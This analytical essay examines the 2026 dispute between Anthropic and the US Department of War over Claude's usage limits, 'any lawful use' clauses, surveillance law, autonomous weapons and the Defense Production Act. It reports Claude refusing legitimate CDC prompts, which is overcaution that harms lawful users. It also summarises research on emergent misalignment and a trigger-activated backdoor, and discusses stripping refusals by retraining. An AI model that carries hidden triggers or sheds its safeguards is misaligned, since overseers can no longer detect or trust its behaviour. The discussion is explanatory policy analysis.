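The government argues that elected officials should decide how the armed forces operate, that Anthropic's limits intrude on those decisions, and that the law constrains the officials well enough. If these premises are true, the department has an excellent reason to reject a contract that contains the limits and to buy from OpenAI or anyone else who will leave them out.

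To force a developer such as Anthropic to supply a model, an elected government needs a reason why that company must contribute, beyond the fact that officials are entitled to run the war. Similarly, voters may choose a government that decides where to build an air base, but to take a farmer's field for it, the government needs a further justification, such as a pressing need that no other land can meet, and it usually has to pay. A national emergency with no substitute for Claude might justify making Anthropic sell, but Hegseth's remark that he had plenty of other vendors suggests that there were substitutes.

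This gap is easy to miss because the phrase "no supplier may add limits" has more than one meaning. It can mean that the department should not accept such limits, which the premises support. It can also mean that a company does wrong by asking for them, or that the government may override or punish a company that asks. Thayer objects to a supplier that stays inside military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations", but even that objection would no longer apply once the department removed the supplier.

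According to the Center for American Progress, Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, regarded cancelling the contract as the normal way out of a deadlock and called using the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude "the quasi-nationalization of a frontier lab". Ball later joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers, who surely care about civilian control of the armed forces.

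Thompson does want to go beyond cancelling a contract, and he recognises that this takes a different argument. He calls his "much more basic and brutal" than Luckey's appeal to democracy. Some capabilities, he argues, are powerful enough to restrict what the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, for example, but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Amodei himself has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that important, Thompson reasons, a company that controls it and claims independence from the government is building a rival centre of power, which no state will tolerate. He concludes that Anthropic must either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei, though he says he doesn't want Anthropic destroyed.

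The technology journalist Nilay Patel called this a "full-throated case for fascism", while Gruber read the same passage as a case against rule by corporations. Thompson's argument may well be right as a forecast of how governments behave, but it has little force as a justification, since "might makes right" would equally support the company if the company turned out to be stronger. Thompson also admits that today's models do not come close to rivalling the military.

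The clause Hegseth demanded would not remove the danger Thompson describes either. A developer that agrees to "all lawful uses" keeps its weights, its researchers and its ability to build the next model, and its chief executive is still unelected. If private control of such a powerful technology is the problem, it applies to OpenAI as much as to Anthropic.

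## What a developer can enforce by technical means

The control a developer keeps over a model after selling it depends on where the model runs and who can change its weights. Anthropic has a good deal of control over commercial Claude and almost none over a copy on a military network.

### Three safeguards and what survives delivery

Commercial Claude has what Judge Lin described as three layers of protection: training, classifiers and a usage policy. They differ in how much they still protect after the model is delivered to a customer. Anthropic finishes the training before anyone uses the model, so any refusals the model has learned go wherever the weights go. A classifier protects only where someone runs it and lets it act. A usage policy depends on the customer's promise, and the developer cannot object to a breach until it discovers one.

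Suppose an analyst in the Department of War gives Claude Gov a million commercial location records and asks who regularly visits a certain union hall and where they live. Claude Gov might decline, because Anthropic's training still shapes its answers. But Anthropic makes this version for intelligence work, and the department wanted it for tasks like sorting records. The monitoring program gives the prompt a risk score, perhaps a high one, but the score stays where Anthropic cannot read it, and the program cannot stop the answer. Unless Claude Gov declines, the analyst gets the list. If the request is part of a programme of mass surveillance, it breaches the usage policy, but nobody at Anthropic finds out.

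The two courts give different impressions of how much training restricts Claude. Judge Lin treated the ban on the two disputed uses as a matter of contract alone, while the D.C. Circuit majority stressed that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Both can be right. Anthropic trains general caution into its models, and some of it may remain in Claude Gov, but that is not a technical ban on mass surveillance. Training mostly teaches a model to recognise kinds of request, and a model has only the material it is given. A request to match two lists of names looks much the same whether the lists contain smugglers or protesters. A contract can forbid a use because of its purpose, even if the request looks ordinary.

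### What Anthropic can do after handing over a model

In his memo of 2 March, Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also thought Claude might contain backdoors (hidden means of access) and might "degrade as new data is introduced" by the company. These would be sensible worries about most online software, because vendors keep updating it while it is in use.

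A deployed copy of Claude is fixed and does not learn from the people who use it. Anthropic can change it only by giving the department or a prime contractor a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before they approve it for operations. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, though it responds to feedback. It therefore has great influence over the model before the handover and none afterwards, until the customer wants another version.

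Much of this comes from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who has an interest in describing his company as powerless. But the department operates the systems and could have contradicted him by describing a single remote connection, and it offered no such evidence. The government's lawyers relied on his account of the testing in their argument, and Judge Lin said she would have reached the same conclusion without the declaration. The account is about as reliable as evidence from an interested witness can be. It applies to national security systems, not to customers who use Claude over the internet.

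### Who runs the model

A government can use a frontier model on the developer's computers, on a cloud contractor's computers, or on its own computers with full possession of the weights.

| | Developer hosts the model | Cloud contractor hosts the model | State holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cut off service | The developer, at once | The contractor; the developer has to ask it to | Only the state |
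| Who can watch use | The developer, within its privacy terms | The contractor or the customer, depending on the set-up | Only the state |
| Who can retrain | The developer | The developer, and the contractor if its access and contract allow | The state, if it has the staff and computers |

When the developer hosts the model, every request passes through its machines. Within a day, it can block an answer, replace the model or suspend an agency that broke the usage policy. This comes closest to the power SpaceX had over Starlink in Ukraine. That control gives a military strong grounds to refuse the arrangement. The military would also have to send secrets to a company's computers and rely on an outside connection that a classified network is meant not to have. Developer hosting suits civilian agencies better, and the developer's control could matter there because police and immigration agencies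 can also carry out surveillance.

When a cloud contractor runs the model for the state, the developer can only ask the contractor to stop the servers, or sue. The contractor's response will depend largely on what it has to lose. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) names Google and Amazon Web Services as the only publicly held companies that own 10 per cent or more of its stock. Amazon and Google are also large Pentagon contractors. Either company would want to keep both relationships, and would probably hesitate to cut off a military customer because Anthropic alleged a breach of contract.

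Claude Gov falls between a contractor's service and a model in the state's hands, because Anthropic delivers it either to a contractor or to the department itself. An operator with a model on its own network may still be unable to retrain it, if the copy is locked so that it answers prompts but the operator cannot open the weights. Who can read and change the weights therefore matters more than where they are stored.

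If a state can do both, the developer no longer has any technical control over that copy. It cannot see what the state does with the copy or take it back. It may still have a legal claim, and it still knows how to build the next model.

Even a developer that hosts its own model is subject to the laws of the countries where it has servers and staff. Its ability to suspend an agency's account would give it little control if the agency could lawfully order it to keep the account open.

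### Why trained refusals travel but do not bind the holder

The same weights that produce a useful answer about fertiliser also produce the refusal to help with a bomb, so the refusal is not a separate rule that an engineer could find and read. Anyone who copies the weights also copies the refusals. Unlike a classifier on the developer's servers, the refusals keep working on a submarine with no outside connection, or after the developer has gone bankrupt.

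Researchers have repeatedly found that further training can weaken or remove a model's refusals if they hold its weights. In a large government, though, the people who can retrain a model are usually not the ones who send it prompts. An officer who wants the model to produce an improper list tonight would have to persuade a technical unit to retrain it, find the computers, and probably leave a trail of emails. Refusals may therefore constrain a rogue official more than a determined government, which is part of the appeal of training models to refuse unlawful orders.

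### What retraining costs

A government that wants to retrain a model needs people who can choose the training material, notice when the model has become worse at something else, and try again. Few people have done this work on a frontier model, and many of them work for the developers. The department tests finished models, which is a different skill. But a government can hire contractors or turn to a rival company, so the shortage mainly causes delay and expense.

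Adjusting a finished model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch, but it still requires enough advanced chips to hold and alter a very large model. A rich state can pay for these, while a small state, or a single agency acting without approval from above, might struggle to.

Losing access to later versions is harder to fix with money. Each new Claude model completely replaces its predecessor, so the government would have to repeat its changes on every new model, and a developer that objected would not want to hand over another one. If a copy falls behind the frontier within three months, as jhallard estimated, and retraining and testing took two months, the government would have about one month with an altered model that was still among the best.

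Retraining can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks in which each answer contained a security flaw and did not tell the user about it. They then asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to relieve boredom. On eight selected questions, the researchers classed about 20 per cent of its answers as misaligned, such as those that recommended something dangerous or argued that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. An expanded version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in Nature in January 2026, reported rates as high as 50 per cent.

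The model's behavior depended heavily on the apparent purpose of the flawed code. When the researchers kept the flaws but had the user request them for a computer security class, the model's other answers stayed normal. In another variant, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular signal, so a tester who did not know the signal would have found nothing wrong.

Betley and colleagues trained bad behaviour into a model, which is different from removing a refusal. Their closest test of removing limits was a comparison model trained to comply with harmful requests. It complied far more often than the insecure-code model did, but gave hardly any misaligned answers to the unrelated questions. Their results therefore do not prove that removing a model's limits makes it dangerous, which is roughly what Lee and colleagues claimed about Claude. A government that removed a refusal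 would not necessarily end up with a model that was misaligned in other ways.

In the experiments, a small amount of training with a narrow aim had wide effects that the researchers had not expected and that tests of coding alone would have missed. A government that retrained a model for targeting or intelligence work would therefore have to test its behavior in many other areas too. This would take time and leave some doubt, but retraining would still be possible.

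### The cost of refusals to a lawful user

Trained refusals also obstruct people who are doing nothing wrong. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The model cannot check who is asking, and it may have refused because Anthropic trains it not to help with biological weapons, which involve some of the same organisms that scientists who fight epidemics have to ask about.

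During the repair, Anthropic told the department in an email that the problem was "now almost resolved". The word "almost" suggests that the repair took some time, even though the developer was willing and nobody objected to the customer's work. The repair could begin only after a legitimate user ran into the refusal and Anthropic heard about it.

According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit found the department's fear of refusals during operations reasonable, relying on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at "one agency", apparently the CDC. The incident is weak evidence for that fear, because the department used a different model and tested it before relying on it. Still, no test can include every prompt that a war will produce, and any model that has learned to refuse something may refuse at the wrong moment. The developer could not correct a copy on a classified network the same day, and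 soldiers under fire cannot wait for a fix as a public health agency usually can.

### The black-box worry

A buyer may also fear limits it has not discovered. When the D.C. Circuit heard the case on 19 May 2026, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", Bloomberg reported. Sharon Swingle, for the government, said that Anthropic might have built red lines into the software without the government's knowledge. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* said that one of the panel's main concerns was this opacity and whether it justified the designation. At a hearing before Judge Lin on 30 July, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department had trouble evaluating them, according to Fortune (2026).

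Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission. This addresses the fear of interference during an operation but not Swingle's concern, because a hidden limit would already be in the model when Anthropic delivered it.

Her worry has a basis, because a model's files contain an enormous quantity of numbers and no list of forbidden tasks. The practical way to look for a limit is to give the model many prompts and study the answers. This can reveal a hidden refusal but cannot rule one out, since the refusal may appear only in circumstances that nobody thought to try. The variant of GPT-4o that misbehaved only after a signal is a laboratory example of such a fault.

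However, the worry applies to every frontier model. The government conceded before Judge Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model, so opacity gives it no reason to prefer OpenAI's. Its lawyers argued instead that where tests cannot settle the matter, the buyer has to rely on the supplier's good faith, and that the department no longer believed in Anthropic's. That is a sensible reason to choose a different supplier. The two courts disagreed on whether it can legally justify a ban, partly because the D.C. Circuit held that a developer can "manipulate" a product just by training restrictions into it.

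Opacity is also a problem for a government that wants to retrain a model. If the department's tests cannot show whether Anthropic hid a refusal in Claude, they also cannot show whether the department's own engineers have removed every refusal or introduced a new fault. If the department trusted its tests enough to use a retrained model in combat, it would have little reason to distrust them when the original model passed.

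### How long a technical limit lasts

A developer that hosts its own model can cut off a government's access within minutes, and the cutoff lasts until the government finds another supplier or a lawful way to compel the developer. If the government has weights it can alter, the model's refusals last only until the government retrains it. The developer's only remaining leverage is to withhold newer models, which works as long as they are much better than the old ones.

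The ban on Claude gives a rough idea of how soon a government can do without one developer. After the President's post, the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked access to Claude with immediate effect. Anthropic's models were off the Treasury's systems within about a week, and the Department of War gave itself 180 days to stop using them. These are times for giving up Claude, and finding a substitute could take longer. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling its staff to identify possible alternatives, although it had already announced that it would disable Claude. The government also chose to stop using Claude. If Anthropic had withdrawn the service without warning, the agencies would have had no time to prepare.

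A single developer's refusal might therefore inconvenience a civilian agency for a few weeks and the military for several months. Both estimates assume another company will sell a comparable model without the limits. If none would, the refusal could remain effective until the government learned to build a frontier model itself or forced a company to build one.

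## What an "any lawful use" clause permits and forbids

The clause that Hegseth ordered into the Department of War's AI contracts makes the law the only limit on what officials may do with a model. In his memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) committed itself to models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until early July, to add the clause. The order does not bind civilian agencies, which sign their own contracts.

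The clause permits only lawful uses, so an unlawful use breaches the contract as well as the law. A supplier that accepts the clause keeps this one protection, but its value depends on what the law forbids and who decides what the law means.

"Lawful" covers rules of very different strength. The executive cannot amend the Constitution or a statute, but the President can quickly replace an executive order. The Secretary can rewrite a departmental directive, and a use that breaks one may still be lawful, because a directive is an instruction to the department's own staff. The same clause can therefore come to permit more without any change to the contract, or less if Congress passes a stricter law.

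FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which free speech and civil liberties groups filed in the California case, describes the demand as permission for any purpose that the Pentagon "deems" lawful. The wording is hostile but accurate for most uses, because no judge rules on them beforehand.

The National Security Agency's collection of phone records shows how broadly the government can interpret the law. A statute let the government demand business records "relevant" to a foreign intelligence investigation. Government lawyers secretly concluded that practically every American call record was relevant because some might later prove useful. On that basis the agency collected records of nearly all calls to, from and within the United States for almost a decade, according to *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups,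 filed in support of Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. A federal appeals court rejected the government's reading in 2015. Until then, the government would have told a supplier that had agreed to "any lawful use" that the programme was lawful, if it told the supplier about the programme at all.

### The Fourth Amendment and records that companies hold

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures and requires probable cause for a warrant. Much of the argument about surveillance concerns what counts as a search. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect some records people share with a company, such as bank records and the phone numbers they dial. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Smartphone users share far more with companies than a bank customer did in 1976, including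 where they sleep.

The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained records showing which phone masts a suspect's phone had connected to, and the Court held that getting seven days of such records was a search that required a warrant. It was troubled that the police could compile such a detailed record so easily, that the database covered everyone, and that it let them trace people's past movements.

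On 29 June 2026 the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, the police had Google identify the phones near the scene. The Court held that this was a search even though the police wanted only two hours of data (ZwillGen, *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches*, 2026). The Court was divided, and Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority (Bomboy, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*, 2026).

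Neither case involved a government agency that bought the data. Two passages of the *Chatrie* opinion, which Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) quotes, suggest different answers about such purchases. The Court wrote that a person has "a reasonable expectation of privacy in records about his cell phone's location", which would seem to apply however the government gets the records. But it also wrote that the police intruded on that interest when they "demand[ed]" the information, which an agency buying the data does not do.

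Before *Chatrie*, the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the department, had called *Carpenter* a "narrow" decision that did not address purchases or national security. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees all the intelligence agencies, had suggested that the seller's consent might be enough. *Chatrie* makes the first position harder to defend, but a government lawyer who wants to approve a purchase still has an argument.

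### Section 702 after its repeal

The agencies also hold data they did not buy. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, let them collect foreigners' messages through American communications companies without a separate court order for each target. A special surveillance court approved the general procedures once a year. The ACLU and CDT say the programme has nearly 300,000 targets abroad and takes in hundreds of millions of communications a year, including messages from Americans in touch with a target. Analysts can search these communications for an American's messages without a warrant.

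Sorting this material is an obvious use for a frontier model. The ACLU and CDT cite a New York Times report that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude on information collected under FISA. Even Anthropic's red line apparently allowed a good deal of surveillance that involves Americans.

Section 702 repealed itself on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because existing court orders stay in force until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The surveillance court reportedly approved another year of collection in March. According to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the orders run until 17 March 2027, and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced foreign collection. The House voted in April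 to renew the power until 2029, but the Senate refused to take up the bill in June. By November, some supporters wanted to attach a renewal to a larger bill, possibly the annual defence bill.

Without a renewal, the government will generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An "any lawful use" clause would then permit less than it does now. But in June the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to prepare, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. If the President signed one, the department could claim the collection was still lawful even though Congress had let the authority lapse.

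The rules on searching the collected messages are also open to interpretation. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion piece, describes an undisclosed ruling in which the surveillance court criticised agencies for using filter tools to pull up Americans' messages without logging the searches. A frontier model could make such searches harder to police. An analyst could ask it to summarise every conversation about a certain port without typing an American's name. The summary may still quote several Americans, and it is unclear whether the request counts as a search for them.

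### Profiling a million residents

Suppose an intelligence agency within the department wants to find foreign agents in an American city of a million people. It has a frontier model on "any lawful use" terms. Its purpose is foreign intelligence, so nobody can say it is spying on the residents for its own sake.

The agency first buys a year of location records from a data broker, covering every phone in the city that the broker can track. Under *Chatrie*, demanding the same records from Google would be a search, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether buying them is one. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires a warrant, court order or subpoena only when the government demands certain records from communications or computing providers, and a broker is neither. The department maintains that FISA does not cover purchases. That leaves the department's own 2016 manual, which lets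 intelligence staff collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe that one of the department's functions requires it. The manual's definition of "publicly available" includes information that anyone can buy.

Parts of the military have already done this on a smaller scale. In a January 2021 memo, the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it had bought location data from American phones for two and a half years, and that its staff needed only internal approval to search the data. US Special Operations Command bought a product called Locate X, which lets users draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and trace where else one of them has been. Another broker sold military customers data from a weather app, a Muslim prayer app and dating apps.

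The records identify phones rather than people, so the agency has the model attach names. If a phone is at one address at night and another on weekdays, public records can usually identify its owner. A federal appeals court observed in 2021 that a few points of location history are almost always enough to identify someone. No federal statute clearly regulates this kind of matching. A 2024 policy framework requires intelligence agencies to limit their collection of sensitive personal information as far as is feasible and consistent with their mission.

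Then the model adds what the residents have posted on social media. The Fourth Amendment gives little protection to things people choose to publish, and the FBI and two other agencies have already paid for a platform that gathers all the posts from an area, maps each poster's contacts and estimates their attitudes. However, the Privacy Act of 1974 forbids agencies to keep records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person concerned authorises the record or it is for authorised law enforcement. A note that someone attended a march is such a record. The agency's lawyers would have to argue that an exception covers a million files, probably by treating the hunt for spies as law enforcement.

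Finally, the model writes a profile of each resident, with the person's workplace, place of worship, friends and opinions, and estimates how likely the person is to be a foreign agent. The law protects residents least at this step, which is also the most intrusive. Fourth Amendment cases mostly concern how the government obtains information, and the agency already has all of it. A resident could argue from *Carpenter* that compiling the profile is itself a search, because the Court worried about this kind of effortless compilation. But the ACLU and CDT point out that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has dealt with AI's ability to compile such profiles for a whole population.

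FISA sets a stricter rule if the agency wants to use the results to tap someone's phone, requiring an individual court order and probable cause. Suppose the city has 100 foreign agents, and the model catches 99 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags about 10,100 people, roughly 10,000 of them innocent. No judge should accept a flag that is wrong 99 times out of 100 as probable cause. The law would therefore protect innocent people from wiretaps, but not from being profiled. If the agency also had access to section 702 material, it could search that for the flagged residents' messages without a warrant.

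Unlike the advertisers who buy the same records, the government can arrest people or put them on a watchlist. Defenders of its purchases can reply that a foreign spy service can buy the records too, and it does seem odd to forbid an American agency to look at something for sale to almost anyone. But the Office of the Director of National Intelligence itself wrote that the government would never have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices, and that smartphones have had this effect anyway.

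The department could therefore truthfully say that it considers mass surveillance of Americans illegal, and still consider each step of this programme lawful. Its lawyers would describe the programme as a search for foreign agents in publicly available information. A court might disagree, particularly about the purchase, given *Chatrie*, and about the posts, given the Privacy Act. But an "any lawful use" clause gives the supplier no separate ground for objecting while the law is unsettled.

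### Autonomous weapons and "appropriate" human judgment

The law leaves even more to the department when a model directs a weapon. The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a policy directive that the department first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. It also requires rigorous testing under realistic conditions.

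Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the department distinguishes three levels of autonomy. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets while a person watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The department's directive sets conditions for all three and bans none. According to a statement that Breaking Defense quoted when the directive was released, it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

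Suppose a commander sends armed drones controlled by a model into an area ten kilometres across, with orders to destroy any mobile rocket launcher they find there in the next two hours. The model decides that a vehicle is a launcher and fires. Anthropic's red line forbids this. But the commander chose the place, the time and the kind of target, and the department could well consider that an appropriate level of human judgment, since the directive does not specify how much is required. For present models, the testing requirement may be a more serious obstacle than the requirement for human judgment.

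The directive also does not apply to cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. A model that reads intelligence reports and recommends targets to an officer is probably not a weapon system, even if the officer approves each target within seconds. The January memorandum includes plans for this kind of use, with AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

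Because the directive is only a policy, officials can waive or rewrite it. The January memorandum set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive "non-statutory requirements", and it lists testing and certification among the things that can delay new technology. On its face, that power covers the directive. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. That deadline passed in early September. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the order, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks to American troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement.

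Congress could limit the department's discretion by law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute, where the board could not change it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the draft would also forbid the military to use AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, and that the text does not explain what human judgment would involve. Even undefined, the standard would be harder to discard in a statute than in a directive, but the department would still decide what is appropriate in most cases.

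The law of armed conflict applies even if the directive is changed or withdrawn. It requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to call off an attack likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. These rules govern how an attack is carried out and do not require a person to choose each target. Using the model to attack launchers in a busy city would be unlawful if it often mistook buses for launchers, but might be legal if it distinguished them as well as a good pilot does.

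Amodei's worry that Claude is not yet reliable enough is therefore partly a legal argument, and a careful military lawyer might agree with him. Anthropic's terms would have ruled out the use in advance because of the company's doubts about its model, whereas the department's terms leave officials to weigh the test results themselves. Hegseth's memorandum states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

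### OpenAI's terms and those of its rivals

On 28 February OpenAI published parts of its new contract for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract begins by allowing use "for all lawful purposes", and its restrictions mostly refer to existing rules.

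The weapons clause is the clearest example. It forbids the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow for human judgment, a looser standard than human control, so the clause might not cover the drones in the earlier example.

The first version of the surveillance clause was similarly weak. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but an agency that followed its own manual could say its monitoring was constrained. After public criticism, OpenAI announced stronger wording on 2 March. The new text says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and that this rules out deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said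 the department had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited an Axios report that the parties had not formally signed the revision as of 3 March.

On a natural reading, this wording is much stricter than "any lawful use". It forbids the purchase and tracking in the profiling example, where the law is unsettled at best. So the department was apparently willing to accept from OpenAI a limit stricter than existing law, within days of banning Anthropic for insisting on one.

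However, the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could remove much of this protection. ACLU and CDT describe agencies that buy worldwide datasets they know include Americans, then treat the collection of Americans' data as unintentional. The department could also argue that the clause only restates the law, because it opens with "Consistent with applicable laws".

OpenAI says that later changes in the law would not loosen the contract, because it refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". The published wording supports this for testing, where it cites Directive 3000.09 by its 2023 date. Elsewhere it refers to "applicable" law and "Department policy" without a date, which would normally mean the rules in force when the department uses the model. If so, a new directive could weaken the weapons clause without OpenAI's consent.

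OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. The department can use it only through the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers, and engineers with security clearances work alongside the users. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon, which the contract does not allow. That restriction is an obstacle for a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its signals. But Ukraine guided its sea drones over Starlink, and a model in a data centre could send instructions to a weapon over a similar link.

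In an internal memo of 27 February, which The Information later published, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater" and much of their messaging "just straight up lies", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He wrote this before OpenAI strengthened the surveillance clause.

OpenAI in effect makes the opposite charge in its public statement, claiming that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, "including Anthropic's", and that other developers have reduced their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. This is a largely fair description of Claude Gov, since Anthropic could neither see nor stop what the department did with it. Amodei has the better case on the wording of the contracts, because Anthropic's two bans applied regardless of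 what the law or department policy allowed. OpenAI accepted looser promises but has better means of checking whether the department keeps them.

OpenAI's safeguards may also lead to the same dispute Anthropic had. The company says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety measures, while the contract allows the department to use its AI for all lawful purposes. If a classifier blocked a lawful request during an operation, officials could complain of a veto, as they did in February. The passages OpenAI has published do not settle which term would prevail.

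xAI seems to have asked for less. It reportedly agreed to let the military use its model, Grok, in classified settings "without restrictions", as Just Security put it. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describe plans to put Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. If the report about its terms is right, only the law limits what the department does with Grok. OpenAI says it asked the department to offer its own terms to every AI company, which would give xAI or Google the option of something stricter.

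### Detecting a breach and responding to it

Just Security argued in February that a supplier cannot practically audit whether the military uses its model lawfully once the model is part of classified work. OpenAI's arrangement partly addresses this problem, because its classifiers and engineers can see some of what happens. But whether a use is lawful often depends on facts outside the prompt. An engineer who watches the model sort a table of phone locations cannot tell from the table whether the agency bought it, demanded it or obtained a court order for it. The legal opinion that supports the work may be secret even from her. If she becomes suspicious, her clearance restricts whom she can tell.

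A supplier that discovers a breach can end the contract, the remedy OpenAI names, and can cut off the service if it hosts the model. Neither step deletes a million profiles the agency has already stored. The residents are not parties to the contract and probably could not sue to enforce it. The supplier would also have to weigh losing a large customer, and it has seen how the government treated Anthropic for refusing terms before any breach had occurred.

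The contract's wording affects what the supplier would have to prove. If the contract banned mass surveillance by name, the supplier would only have to show that the department had profiled the city's residents. Under an "any lawful use" clause, it would also have to persuade a judge that the profiling was illegal, which could mean winning on a question about purchased data that the Supreme Court has not yet decided.

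## Whether the law lets the government compel a developer

A developer that refuses an "any lawful use" clause keeps its limits only if the government cannot lawfully override the refusal. In February, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to override Anthropic's refusal, but he excluded the company instead, so no court had to decide whether the override would have been lawful. The Act gives the government a strong claim to the product a developer already sells, on the terms the developer already offers. The government's claim to the same product without contractual limits is arguable, and its claim to a retrained model is much weaker. If it demands the weights, or years of further work from the researchers, other statutes and the Constitution limit what it can do.

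### Priorities and allocations

Title I of the Act gives the President two main powers over private companies. The first lets him require companies to put defence work ahead of other work. Suppose Anthropic has promised computing capacity to a bank, and the Department of War places a "rated order", one that carries priority, for the same capacity. Anthropic has to serve the department first. To secure this priority, the President may also require a company to accept a contract it would rather decline.

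The second power, allocation, lets the President decide who gets particular materials, services or facilities, "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defence requires. During the Korean War the government used it to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used the power since.

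Courts have therefore had few chances to interpret these powers. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court read Title I broadly and excused an aircraft maker for late airliner deliveries caused by officials' informal requests to put military work first. But the case concerned only which customer came first, and nobody asked the court whether the government could also rewrite the seller's terms.

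For most orders, the President only has to consider the contract "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and judges would be reluctant to second-guess him. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a further condition: the material must be scarce and essential, and the government must be unable to meet its needs otherwise without seriously disrupting the civilian market. This condition applies when the government wants to control the general distribution of a material among civilians, according to the statutory text quoted in the Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026). An order to supply Claude to one military customer probably would not trigger it.

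A company that wilfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime. The Act sets a maximum fine of $10,000 and a maximum prison sentence of one year. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the possible prison sentence matters to its chief executive. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. Rozenshtein reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI therefore expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order.

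### How long the Act remains in force

Congress renews the Defense Production Act for limited periods and has sometimes let it lapse. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, the most recent gap ran from October to November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that the annual defence bill then moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026. On 2 September the President signed a temporary spending law (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026), which moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026).

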